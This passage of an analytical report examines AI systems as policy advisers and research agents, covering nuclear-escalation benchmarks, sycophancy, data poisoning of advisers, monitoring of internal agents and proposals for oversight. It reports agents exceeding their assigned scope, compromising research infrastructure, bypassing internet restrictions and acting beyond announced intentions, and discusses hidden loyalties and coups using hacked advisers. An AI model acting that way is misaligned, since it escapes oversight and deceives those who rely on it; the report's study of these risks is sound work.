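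An adviser is supposed to set out options and risks for someone else, which is a different job from playing a leader. One of Payne's two leaders was a risk-taking premier who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order, and a model playing him may escalate because escalation fits the role. Rivera and colleagues made the same distinction between advising and leading. They thought advice seemed safer because a person oversees it, but they warned that leaders might come to follow it with little thought.

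Researchers at CSIS and the data company Scale AI have tested seven models in a role closer to an adviser's. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), they gave the models 400 short scenarios and asked how a named country should respond. In one, a country that has declared a border treaty void can either accept the old border after all or quickly move troops into the disputed area.

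When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. None did so for China, India or Russia. The countries did not all face the same scenarios, but the results were mostly similar when the researchers used only the shared scenarios.

Those models are also out of date. A second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed country faces a crisis, and the model recommends one of five responses: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times with the options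 in random order. They collected about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, the rate at which models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. GLM's nuclear recommendations were nearly all threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often, at 58%, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. An institution that chose the model most likely to recommend no escalation would therefore have chosen the one most likely to recommend nuclear use.

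These rates are much lower than those in Payne's games, which gives some support to the objection about role-playing. But the crises and options also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the role.

The advice was often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. In one example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended threatening conventional force four times and using it once. If that split is typical for the question, a minister who asked once would have about a one-in-five chance of being advised to use force. An office can reduce this risk with little effort by asking many times and showing the minister how the answers divide.

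The advice also varied by country, with seven of the eight models recommending nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This is not necessarily a fault, since good advice for a weak, isolated state may differ from good advice for a strong one. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which differences are justified.

### How much the prompt changes the advice

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models recommend nuclear options more often. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found much larger effects in an artificial game. Nine models each advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In the last round, a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians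 or ethics, and they said that the country's leaders expected to win.

When the country was already winning and did not need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Touchent then specified which language the model had to reason in. With an English prompt, it recommended a strike in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English therefore more than doubled the original English rate, though it was unrelated to strategy. Five of the nine models showed no such language effect, mostly because they recommended a strike in nearly every run.

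These are not estimates of what a model would tell a real president. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, and Touchent presented the task as an academic game partly to avoid these refusals. But an institution could also avoid them by accident if it built a planning tool whose instructions described war as a contest to win.

All three recent studies tested GPT-5.2. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games, recommended nuclear options in at most 23% of its crisis answers on the benchmark, and recommended a strike at least 93% of the time in Touchent's game. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies differ in so many ways, but they do mean that a ministry cannot take a model's record in one kind of crisis exercise as evidence of how it will advise in another.

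Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as an opportunity. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried changes that any user could make:

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
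| Asking the model to weigh its objectives against the risks | 28% |
| Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost nothing | 48% |
| Asking it to consider how to de-escalate | 57% |

Nuclear actions fell to zero with the last change. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because governments are adopting the models anyway and users can control these tendencies.

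The results are good evidence that prompts can make this model less aggressive, but weaker evidence that prompts can make its advice sound. The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that backed down in every dispute would also score well. An official who wanted a war could use the same method to make the model more aggressive. Reducing randomness makes the model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

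More generally, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is currently no method for verifying whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. Its example is two countries that sign an arms control agreement while each relies on its own AI model to help make decisions.

None of these experiments gave the advice to a human leader and measured whether the leader decided better. The cadets' aircraft experiment tested how people respond to advice, but on a task with a right answer. A closer test would have teams of experienced officials play the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and have outside experts judge their decisions without knowing which teams had help.

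### Flattery

An adviser can mislead a government without stating anything false. Suppose a president who favours sanctions asks a model to assess them. If the model gives four sound reasons in favour and mentions the main objection in half a sentence, the president comes away more certain than the evidence justifies. According to Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier counts obsequious and overconfident answers among the unsettling features of today's systems. He blames choices by the companies that build the systems and does not think the technology has to work this way.

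Models do not always flatter the people they advise, though. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) includes 2,000 scenarios in which a model advised a company vice president on an investment. The vice president proposed putting more money into an earlier choice in half of them and moving the money elsewhere in the other half. The model supported putting more money into the earlier choice in 28 of the 1,000 cases where the vice president proposed doing so, but in 492 of the 1,000 where the vice president proposed moving it.

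That is closer to contrariness than to flattery, but it is also a fault, because the vice president's opinion should not change the advice in either direction if it contains no new information about the investment. The result comes from business decisions, so it does not show how models treat presidents. But a government can use the same design by asking about a policy several times, sometimes saying that the minister supports it and sometimes that the minister opposes it, to see whether the recommendation changes. A simpler precaution is for officials to ask for advice without revealing the minister's view.

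### Framing

Advisers often frame a choice by leaving things out. In Touchent's game, one English answer recommended a strike because it would remove all uncertainty and the opponent could not retaliate. Both points were true under the rules, but the answer did not mention that the strike would kill people.

When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet used moral or humanitarian terms in 43% of its English answers, compared with 80% in Japanese and 93% in French. Among the English answers, it recommended a strike in one of the 13 that used such terms and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The model produced the reasoning and the decision together, so this does not prove that using those terms caused the restraint. But a leader who received one of those 11 answers would have read only about the advantages of a strike that would kill a great many people.

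Officials can also distort advice through the options they offer. In the 2025 benchmark, every model became less likely to recommend a high level of intervention when the researchers added a moderate option. Jensen and colleagues concluded that models tend to avoid extremes when a middle option is available. If an official asks whether to bomb a facility or do nothing, the model may recommend bombing even though it would have recommended an inspection if that had been an option. Asking the model to list the options before it recommends one would help, as would having a second team draw up its own list.

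### Tampering

Schneier's strongest warning is that once an AI system makes recommendations to a government, "that means it will be hacked." He has good grounds for this prediction. Governments already break into each other's electricity grids and databases, and an AI system that shapes decisions would be at least as valuable a target. An attacker may not need to break in. According to the Harvard Gazette, Schneier said that Russia already manipulates AI training data, and observers see attempts to influence models' answers by flooding the internet with state propaganda.

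Many systems also look up documents before they answer, which gives attackers another way to manipulate the answers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that if those documents are out of date, poorly labelled or deliberately altered, the model can confidently produce bad answers from them. It recommends that agencies record where each source came from, who can change it and what has happened to it since. Such a record would let investigators trace a suspicious recommendation to the file behind it, though it would not improve the model itself.

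A supplier can also influence the advice. Carmem Domingues, a former AI policy adviser to the White House, raised the possibility that a domestic company might accept advertising money from a foreign adversary. Any effect on the model's answers would probably stay hidden. Schneier expects governments to build their own models for sensitive negotiations and pointed to Switzerland's publicly developed Apertus as a forerunner. Public ownership would remove the advertising motive, but the model would still have to learn from text that other governments can influence.

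Careful tampering would be hard to notice because untampered models already differ so much. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models in the nuclear benchmark's crisis scenarios. An attacker could raise the rate at which the most cautious model recommends nuclear options from 8% to 23%, and it would still fall within the range of untampered models. Comparing several independent advisers, as Bostrom suggested for oracles, would reveal frequent disagreements but not which ones came from an attack.

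A better comparison is with the same model's earlier answers to a fixed set of secret questions. Under standard statistical assumptions, and if the answers are independent, an agency would need about 90 answers from before the attack and 90 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 23%. To detect a rise from 8% to 10%, it would need about 3,200 of each. Collecting that many answers is practical with software, but the comparison would miss a change in the model's advice about only one country or company, unless the questions happened to cover it.

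### Staying within a limited task

A system that gives good advice must also keep to its advisory role, and AISI's July 2026 tests showed that agents with internet access do not always keep to their assignment. Even if agents exceeded their limits on only one task in 1,000, an office that ran 500 tasks a day would have a violation about every two days.

Asking an agent what it is about to do is a weak check. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but at the middle and upper levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 60–70% of the time. The game allowed leaders to bluff their rivals, so this does not show that the model would deceive the government it works for. It does show that a current model's actions can match its announcements on small matters and depart from them on large ones, which is a reason to rely on records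 of an agent's actions rather than its stated plans.

An AI adviser with tools should have only the permissions that advising requires. A foreign minister's adviser does not need to send email, but it may need to search the internet, and even searching carries risks. An outsider who saw a series of searches about one foreign harbour could infer that the cabinet is considering a blockade, and a web page could contain hidden instructions for the adviser. The ministry could instead have the adviser search a stored copy of the material it needs, although the copy would be less current.

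AISI's results imply much less about a model that only writes text for a person to read. Such a model has no account it could use to contact a stranger or change a file, so it can cause harm only through someone who acts on its words. It can still exceed its role in what it writes. The Cipher Brief points out that a model may have access to files its user is not cleared to see and could reveal their contents in a summary. The ministry should therefore give the model no more access than the person asking the question has.

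A text-only system is also no longer just an adviser if other software carries out what it writes, as when a planning system automatically turns its recommendations into orders.

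## Whether an advisory stage lasts

In an afternoon, an institution can connect an advisory AI system to software that carries out its recommendations, without anyone recording a decision to delegate. The institution's written policy is therefore weak evidence of whether the system still only gives advice a year later.

Institutions may loosen limits on AI because of rivalry, cost or earned trust. Suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to read every scan that an AI has already read. It might drop the rule because a competing hospital has done so and now reports results sooner, because radiologists are expensive, or because the AI missed fewer tumours than the radiologists in 20,000 double readings. Only rivalry and cost count against staged deployment, since the stages are meant to let limits loosen after good results on the same task. The reasons often occur together, so it helps to ask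 whether the evidence came before the change and whether a bad result would have stopped it.

### AI that helps to build AI

The best-documented change is in AI research, where the companies that make the systems are also among their first users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of that share, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI.

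The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Suppose a training run keeps failing. At AL3, a researcher suggests possible causes and closely directs Claude, which writes and runs most of the tests. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the researcher asks Claude to find and fix the fault, then supervises its work. At AL5, Claude would notice the fault, decide what to do, test a repair and deploy it by itself.

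Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If the models overstated Claude's role equally in both months, the 26% is too high but most of the rise is real. If staff wrote more about their agents by August, part of the rise could come from better records. The index measures how much work Claude leads, not how well Claude does that work, so it cannot show that the larger role was justified.

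In an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR also objected that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up research well before it automated all of it.

The change in people's role is clearer in Anthropic's monitoring figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system examined the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Researchers may still judge the finished work, but the agents' individual actions are well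 past the advisory stage.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether oversight keeps pace with automation and whether automation speeds up new capabilities more than safety work. Anthropic has published data relevant to the second question, but only for a sample week in July, which is too little to show a trend. That week, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work.

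OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

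People were still doing important parts of the job. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

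Earned trust explains some of this growth, because the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI had another AI agent classify the results, and describes no threshold that agents had to pass before researchers could give them longer tasks.

### How saving time puts pressure on review

Cost is also pushing people out of the process. At Anthropic, people's review of code has become the bottleneck because Claude writes code so quickly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

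overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a team spends 80% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The job now takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Review now takes 71% of the team's time. Even if writing took no time, the job would be only five times as fast.

After that, the team can speed up only by reviewing faster or reviewing less. Better tools may make review faster without making it less accurate. If the team instead reads less of the code, it gives up some control to save time, whether or not the AI has become more reliable.

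Going back also becomes harder. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This saves time, but human help may be harder to find if the agents become unavailable or untrustworthy. Coglianese and Lai's advice to test a new system while the experienced staff are still there applies to AI companies as well as government agencies.

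### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the judgement that people at these companies still supply. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

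The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most of the technical faults they met, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the agents' software. This was better than expected. Beforehand, 12 of the project's coauthors took a survey. Of the 11 who answered a question about likely failures, nine thought the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

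Both papers were clear failures as research, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and concluded that no method of that kind would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

Extra criticism from AI did not fix the papers. The agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. They also broke explicit instructions, including a nine-page limit, and the conference would have rejected both papers unread for exceeding it.

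Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The researchers repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better. But in METR's November results, staff found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed, which also suggests that judgement lags behind engineering.

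How much this weakness slows automation depends on how AI progress happens. If progress depends on open-ended questions like these, companies will need people to choose and judge research for some time. If it comes mostly from raising scores that a program can measure, companies could automate much of it even with agents that have poor judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know which is closer to the truth.

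### Advisers in other sciences

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, has a more limited role. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Several agents based on Google's Gemini model then propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them. The scientist receives a list of proposals and decides which to test in the laboratory.

In an early trial, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had worked on the problem for years and had an unpublished answer, which laboratory experiments had shown to be right. After two days, the system's top hypothesis matched it. The match was less surprising than it first appeared, because the team had already published parts of the answer, as Penadés acknowledged, but putting those parts together is still useful work.

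An advisory role is probably easier to maintain in science with slow experiments than in software. If an experiment takes six weeks, removing the one-hour meeting in which a scientist approves it saves almost no time. A software agent that runs a new test every ten minutes would spend most of its time waiting if each one needed such a meeting.

Automated laboratories could reduce this difference. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that directs the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI research. The order calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, and for a review of robotic laboratories where AI could direct experiments. Officials choose which national challenges to work on, but the plan gives AI a part in running the work from the start.

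| Case | Who chose the question | Who ran the work | Who checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "leads" work | Staff | Mostly Claude | Automatic monitors and supervising staff |
| OpenAI's research intern | Staff | Agents, often with human help | Staff judge which results to pursue |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | The original authors | Agents | The original authors |
| Google's AI co-scientist | Scientists | AI proposes, scientists experiment | Scientists, through experiments |
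| Genesis Mission | Federal officials | Scientists and, as planned, AI agents | Depends on the project |

People chose the question in every case, including those where AI now does most of the work. An institution that wants people to keep choosing the questions also needs them to keep checking the results, because researchers who no longer understand those results will struggle to choose the next question well.

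### Anthropic's limits on military use

A supplier can also try to limit what an institution does with AI. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department tested whether a supplier could keep such a limit when a powerful customer objected.

The department began using Claude for military purposes in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion. The first ban limits delegation by keeping Claude from taking over the decision to kill, while the second applies even if a person makes every decision.

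In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his strategy for faster military AI and ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

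The two sets of terms differ because a use can be lawful and still break Anthropic's rules. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, permits some weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each target. The uses permitted by a contract that allows any lawful use also change whenever the government's rules do, and Forethought points out that the department could rescind the directive at any time.

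The government's main argument is about authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes. The Pentagon was concerned that soldiers could die if a model refused a request during an operation. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline to do business with the government, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

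Even people who want strict limits on military AI have some reason to accept this argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company has no obvious place in the chain of authority that Engin and colleagues describe. But they also want a person to take part in every decision to use coercive power, which is closer to Anthropic's first ban than to the department's terms.

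Anthropic argues that the government punished it for a disagreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company claims in its latest petition that the department's reading of the law gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

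### The court rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a provisional ruling for the company on 26 March and a final one on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. She found that the designation did not meet that test and that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency production powers on Anthropic, which would have meant the company was essential to national security. The department also kept negotiating for a contract after the designation.

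The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war.

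On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority did not require a hostile motive, because the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the department had broken the act's rules on advance notice but that the error was harmless. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public advocacy, had prompted the order.

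Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malicious intent too.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every AI developer trains its models, so the reasoning about training could apply to any of them.

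On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards and noting that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

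Judge Lin's injunction still blocks one designation, but the other lets the department exclude Claude from its contracts. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from the Maven targeting system.

Anthropic therefore kept its limits but lost the department as a customer. Its contract could restrict only the department's use of Claude, not its use of other companies' models. Restricting the department itself would require every capable supplier to insist on similar terms, and the ruling gives them more to lose by doing so. Even accepted limits can be hard to enforce. Government contracts often forbid suppliers to retain data, as Forethought notes, so a supplier may never learn of a violation.

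Earned trust played little part in this dispute. The department did not base its demand on a record showing that Claude could safely control weapons, and in its strategy it justified moving faster by citing the fear of falling behind rivals. The dispute is evidence that rivalry can remove a contractual limit, but not that the department then did what the limit had forbidden.

### Pauses and a shelved release

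AI companies did hold back their own systems several times in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with more restrictions. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) on its latest models intended for release. Some research resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed on hold.

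On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that other models were already using almost three times as much computing power as the Astra class. If the Astra class used 100 units, the others used about 293. Astra's use fell by 59 units and the others' rose by 50, so the total fell from 393 to 384, or about 2%. The restriction worked for Astra, but research moved to other models and slowed little overall. The same could happen at an institution that suspends one AI adviser if its staff switch to another.

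Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

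The shelved release is the best example of a stage that held. OpenAI had a test relevant to the model's next role, the model did badly on it, and OpenAI did not release the model despite strong commercial reasons to do so. The training pauses show that a company can reverse a step, but most of the pauses came after incidents in which agents had already escaped their limits. A foreign ministry or a targeting team may not get a second chance after its first serious incident.

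None of this shows that companies will stay at one stage for years. By 1 December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had continued the series. Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone would mainly change who leads, and it wants companies and countries to be able to verify that others are slowing down too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several company leaders called for slower development in September, but Trump rejected new rules. Altman argued that the companies would pace themselves safely, which leaves each company to decide when to end its own pause.

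## Who oversees the institutions that use the systems

A president who uses AI advisers may face as little outside control as a company that decides when to end its own pause. Better advice doesn't fix this, because an accurate and obedient system strengthens whoever instructs it. A system that can plan a fair election campaign can probably also plan how to weaken the courts.

### How a coup could need fewer people

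*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize a country. Its warning is mostly about future systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The report describes three ways AI could reduce this dependence.

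A leader could replace staff with systems that obey only that leader. This could begin without a plot. In one scenario, a military under threat of war hurriedly buys robot soldiers that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might have a company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to the models it helps create, until one of them controls military equipment. Researchers can already train models to deceive users about their aims, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover. However, auditors need enough access to discover it. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model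 did not.

Finally, a small group could have capabilities that nobody else has, which would be dangerous even if the army had no robots. In another scenario, a few officers are the only people cleared to use the best hacking model. They use it to break into the AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on, and make it tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed by seeming inevitable, so this message could be enough. The adviser only gives advice, so keeping AI in an advisory role would not have prevented the coup.

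Human staff can act as a check on the institutions they serve, as they did in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. Forethought notes that various commanders refused orders during the crisis, which probably prevented something worse.

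The attempt failed partly because of the refusals, but the legislators also had to reach the chamber and vote. Many soldiers did go to the assembly, so human staff are an unreliable check. Still, officers who hesitate for an hour can give a legislature time to act, and machines that obeyed the president would have carried out the orders without that delay.

A leader can also abuse power without a coup. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's taxes and business permits examined while leaving supporters alone. An official who finds this improper might delay the work or tell a journalist. Officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, so a government has fair reasons to want less resistance from its staff. But if it automates their work, something else has to stop unlawful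 orders.

### Why secrecy weakens outside checks

Courts, legislatures and suppliers can restrain a government only if they know what it is doing. A court usually needs someone to bring a case, and people can't bring one if they don't know that an AI system selected them for surveillance. A legislative committee may lack the clearance to see a system's records, or the technical staff to understand them. Suppliers whose contracts forbid them to keep data also have trouble knowing how a government uses their systems.

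Forethought is most concerned about military, intelligence, surveillance and police work, where governments have powers that nobody else has. Some secrecy in these fields is necessary, since publishing a list of targets would warn the enemy. But under the usual proposal for staged deployment, security agencies would be among the first to get advanced AI, so the strongest systems would be used where outsiders can see the least of what is being done.

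### The developer as the first user

The company that builds a model has usually been using it for some time before any government gets early access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment, meaning that the system is available only within the organisation that developed it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

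The first users of a model may be a company's whole staff, a single team, or only the chief executive and a few others. They may use it to help with an email or to replace an entire research team. They may also use a version with fewer safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" models that companies keep for research, which comply even with harmful requests. A company has less commercial reason to fix a model's faults if no customer will see them.

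Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence about what companies actually did. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 about their agents' work provide some, but each company chose what to disclose.

Internal use matters more if AI speeds up AI research. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, until using AI to do research raises this to nine times. Efficiency then triples every six months instead of every year, so a six-month delay before release would hide twice as much progress as before. Outsiders might not notice the faster progress, because better software does not require new data centres.

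Such a company could gain the hacking and intelligence abilities of a state without answering to voters. It could also gain power lawfully, by advising governments until they could no longer manage without it. A ministry that asks the company's best model how to regulate the company would already have a serious conflict of interest.

The law may apply to companies' internal use of AI more often than they expect. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that "deploy" could mean more than releasing a product in most of them. Some explicitly include a company's own use. Courts have yet to confirm this interpretation, and several of the texts were only bills.

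They recommend that companies test models for deceptive behaviour before internal use, set rules on who may use them and for what, create a board to oversee these decisions, share key information with selected government agencies and prepare joint emergency plans. A board that the chief executive appoints could easily fail to restrain the chief executive, so sharing information with outsiders is probably the most important of these measures.

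### The objection to early access itself

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues against keeping the most advanced systems within a small circle. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and he expects companies to keep AGI secret for longer because they fear competitors, public anger and being shut down.

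Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was trustworthy, and an even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably end up with a dangerous system they believed was safe. If the system did what they wanted, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

His argument also explains why early government access may not provide oversight. A company that hid its work from the president would risk being shut down if an employee revealed it. If the company tells the president about the work, the president has a reason to treat that employee as a traitor. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress but failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union.

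Kokotajlo used to think openness would make competition worse, but he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway. He wants companies to publish their best internal test results and their case that a system is safe, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He would still keep the models' parameters away from terrorists. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner but thinks company leaders and officials exaggerate this downside, since the main foreign rivals will be spying on them.

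Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project also recommends limiting the gap between the AI that company employees use and the AI available to everyone else. A critic of much of the group's Plan A supports this part because a smaller gap would help people understand AI and share in its benefits.

Wide release also puts people at risk, however. If everyone gets equal access on the same day to a model that finds flaws in hospital software, a hospital with two technicians has to repair its systems before criminals attack them, and patients would suffer if the repairs came too late. A capability that helps one group seize power may also help thousands of people do smaller but still serious harm.

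Davidson and colleagues try to balance the two dangers by treating each kind of capability differently.

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First those who protect critical systems, then more users |
| AI research | Company employees and auditors, so that no small team is far ahead |
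| Strategy and general advice | The public where possible, otherwise many independent groups |
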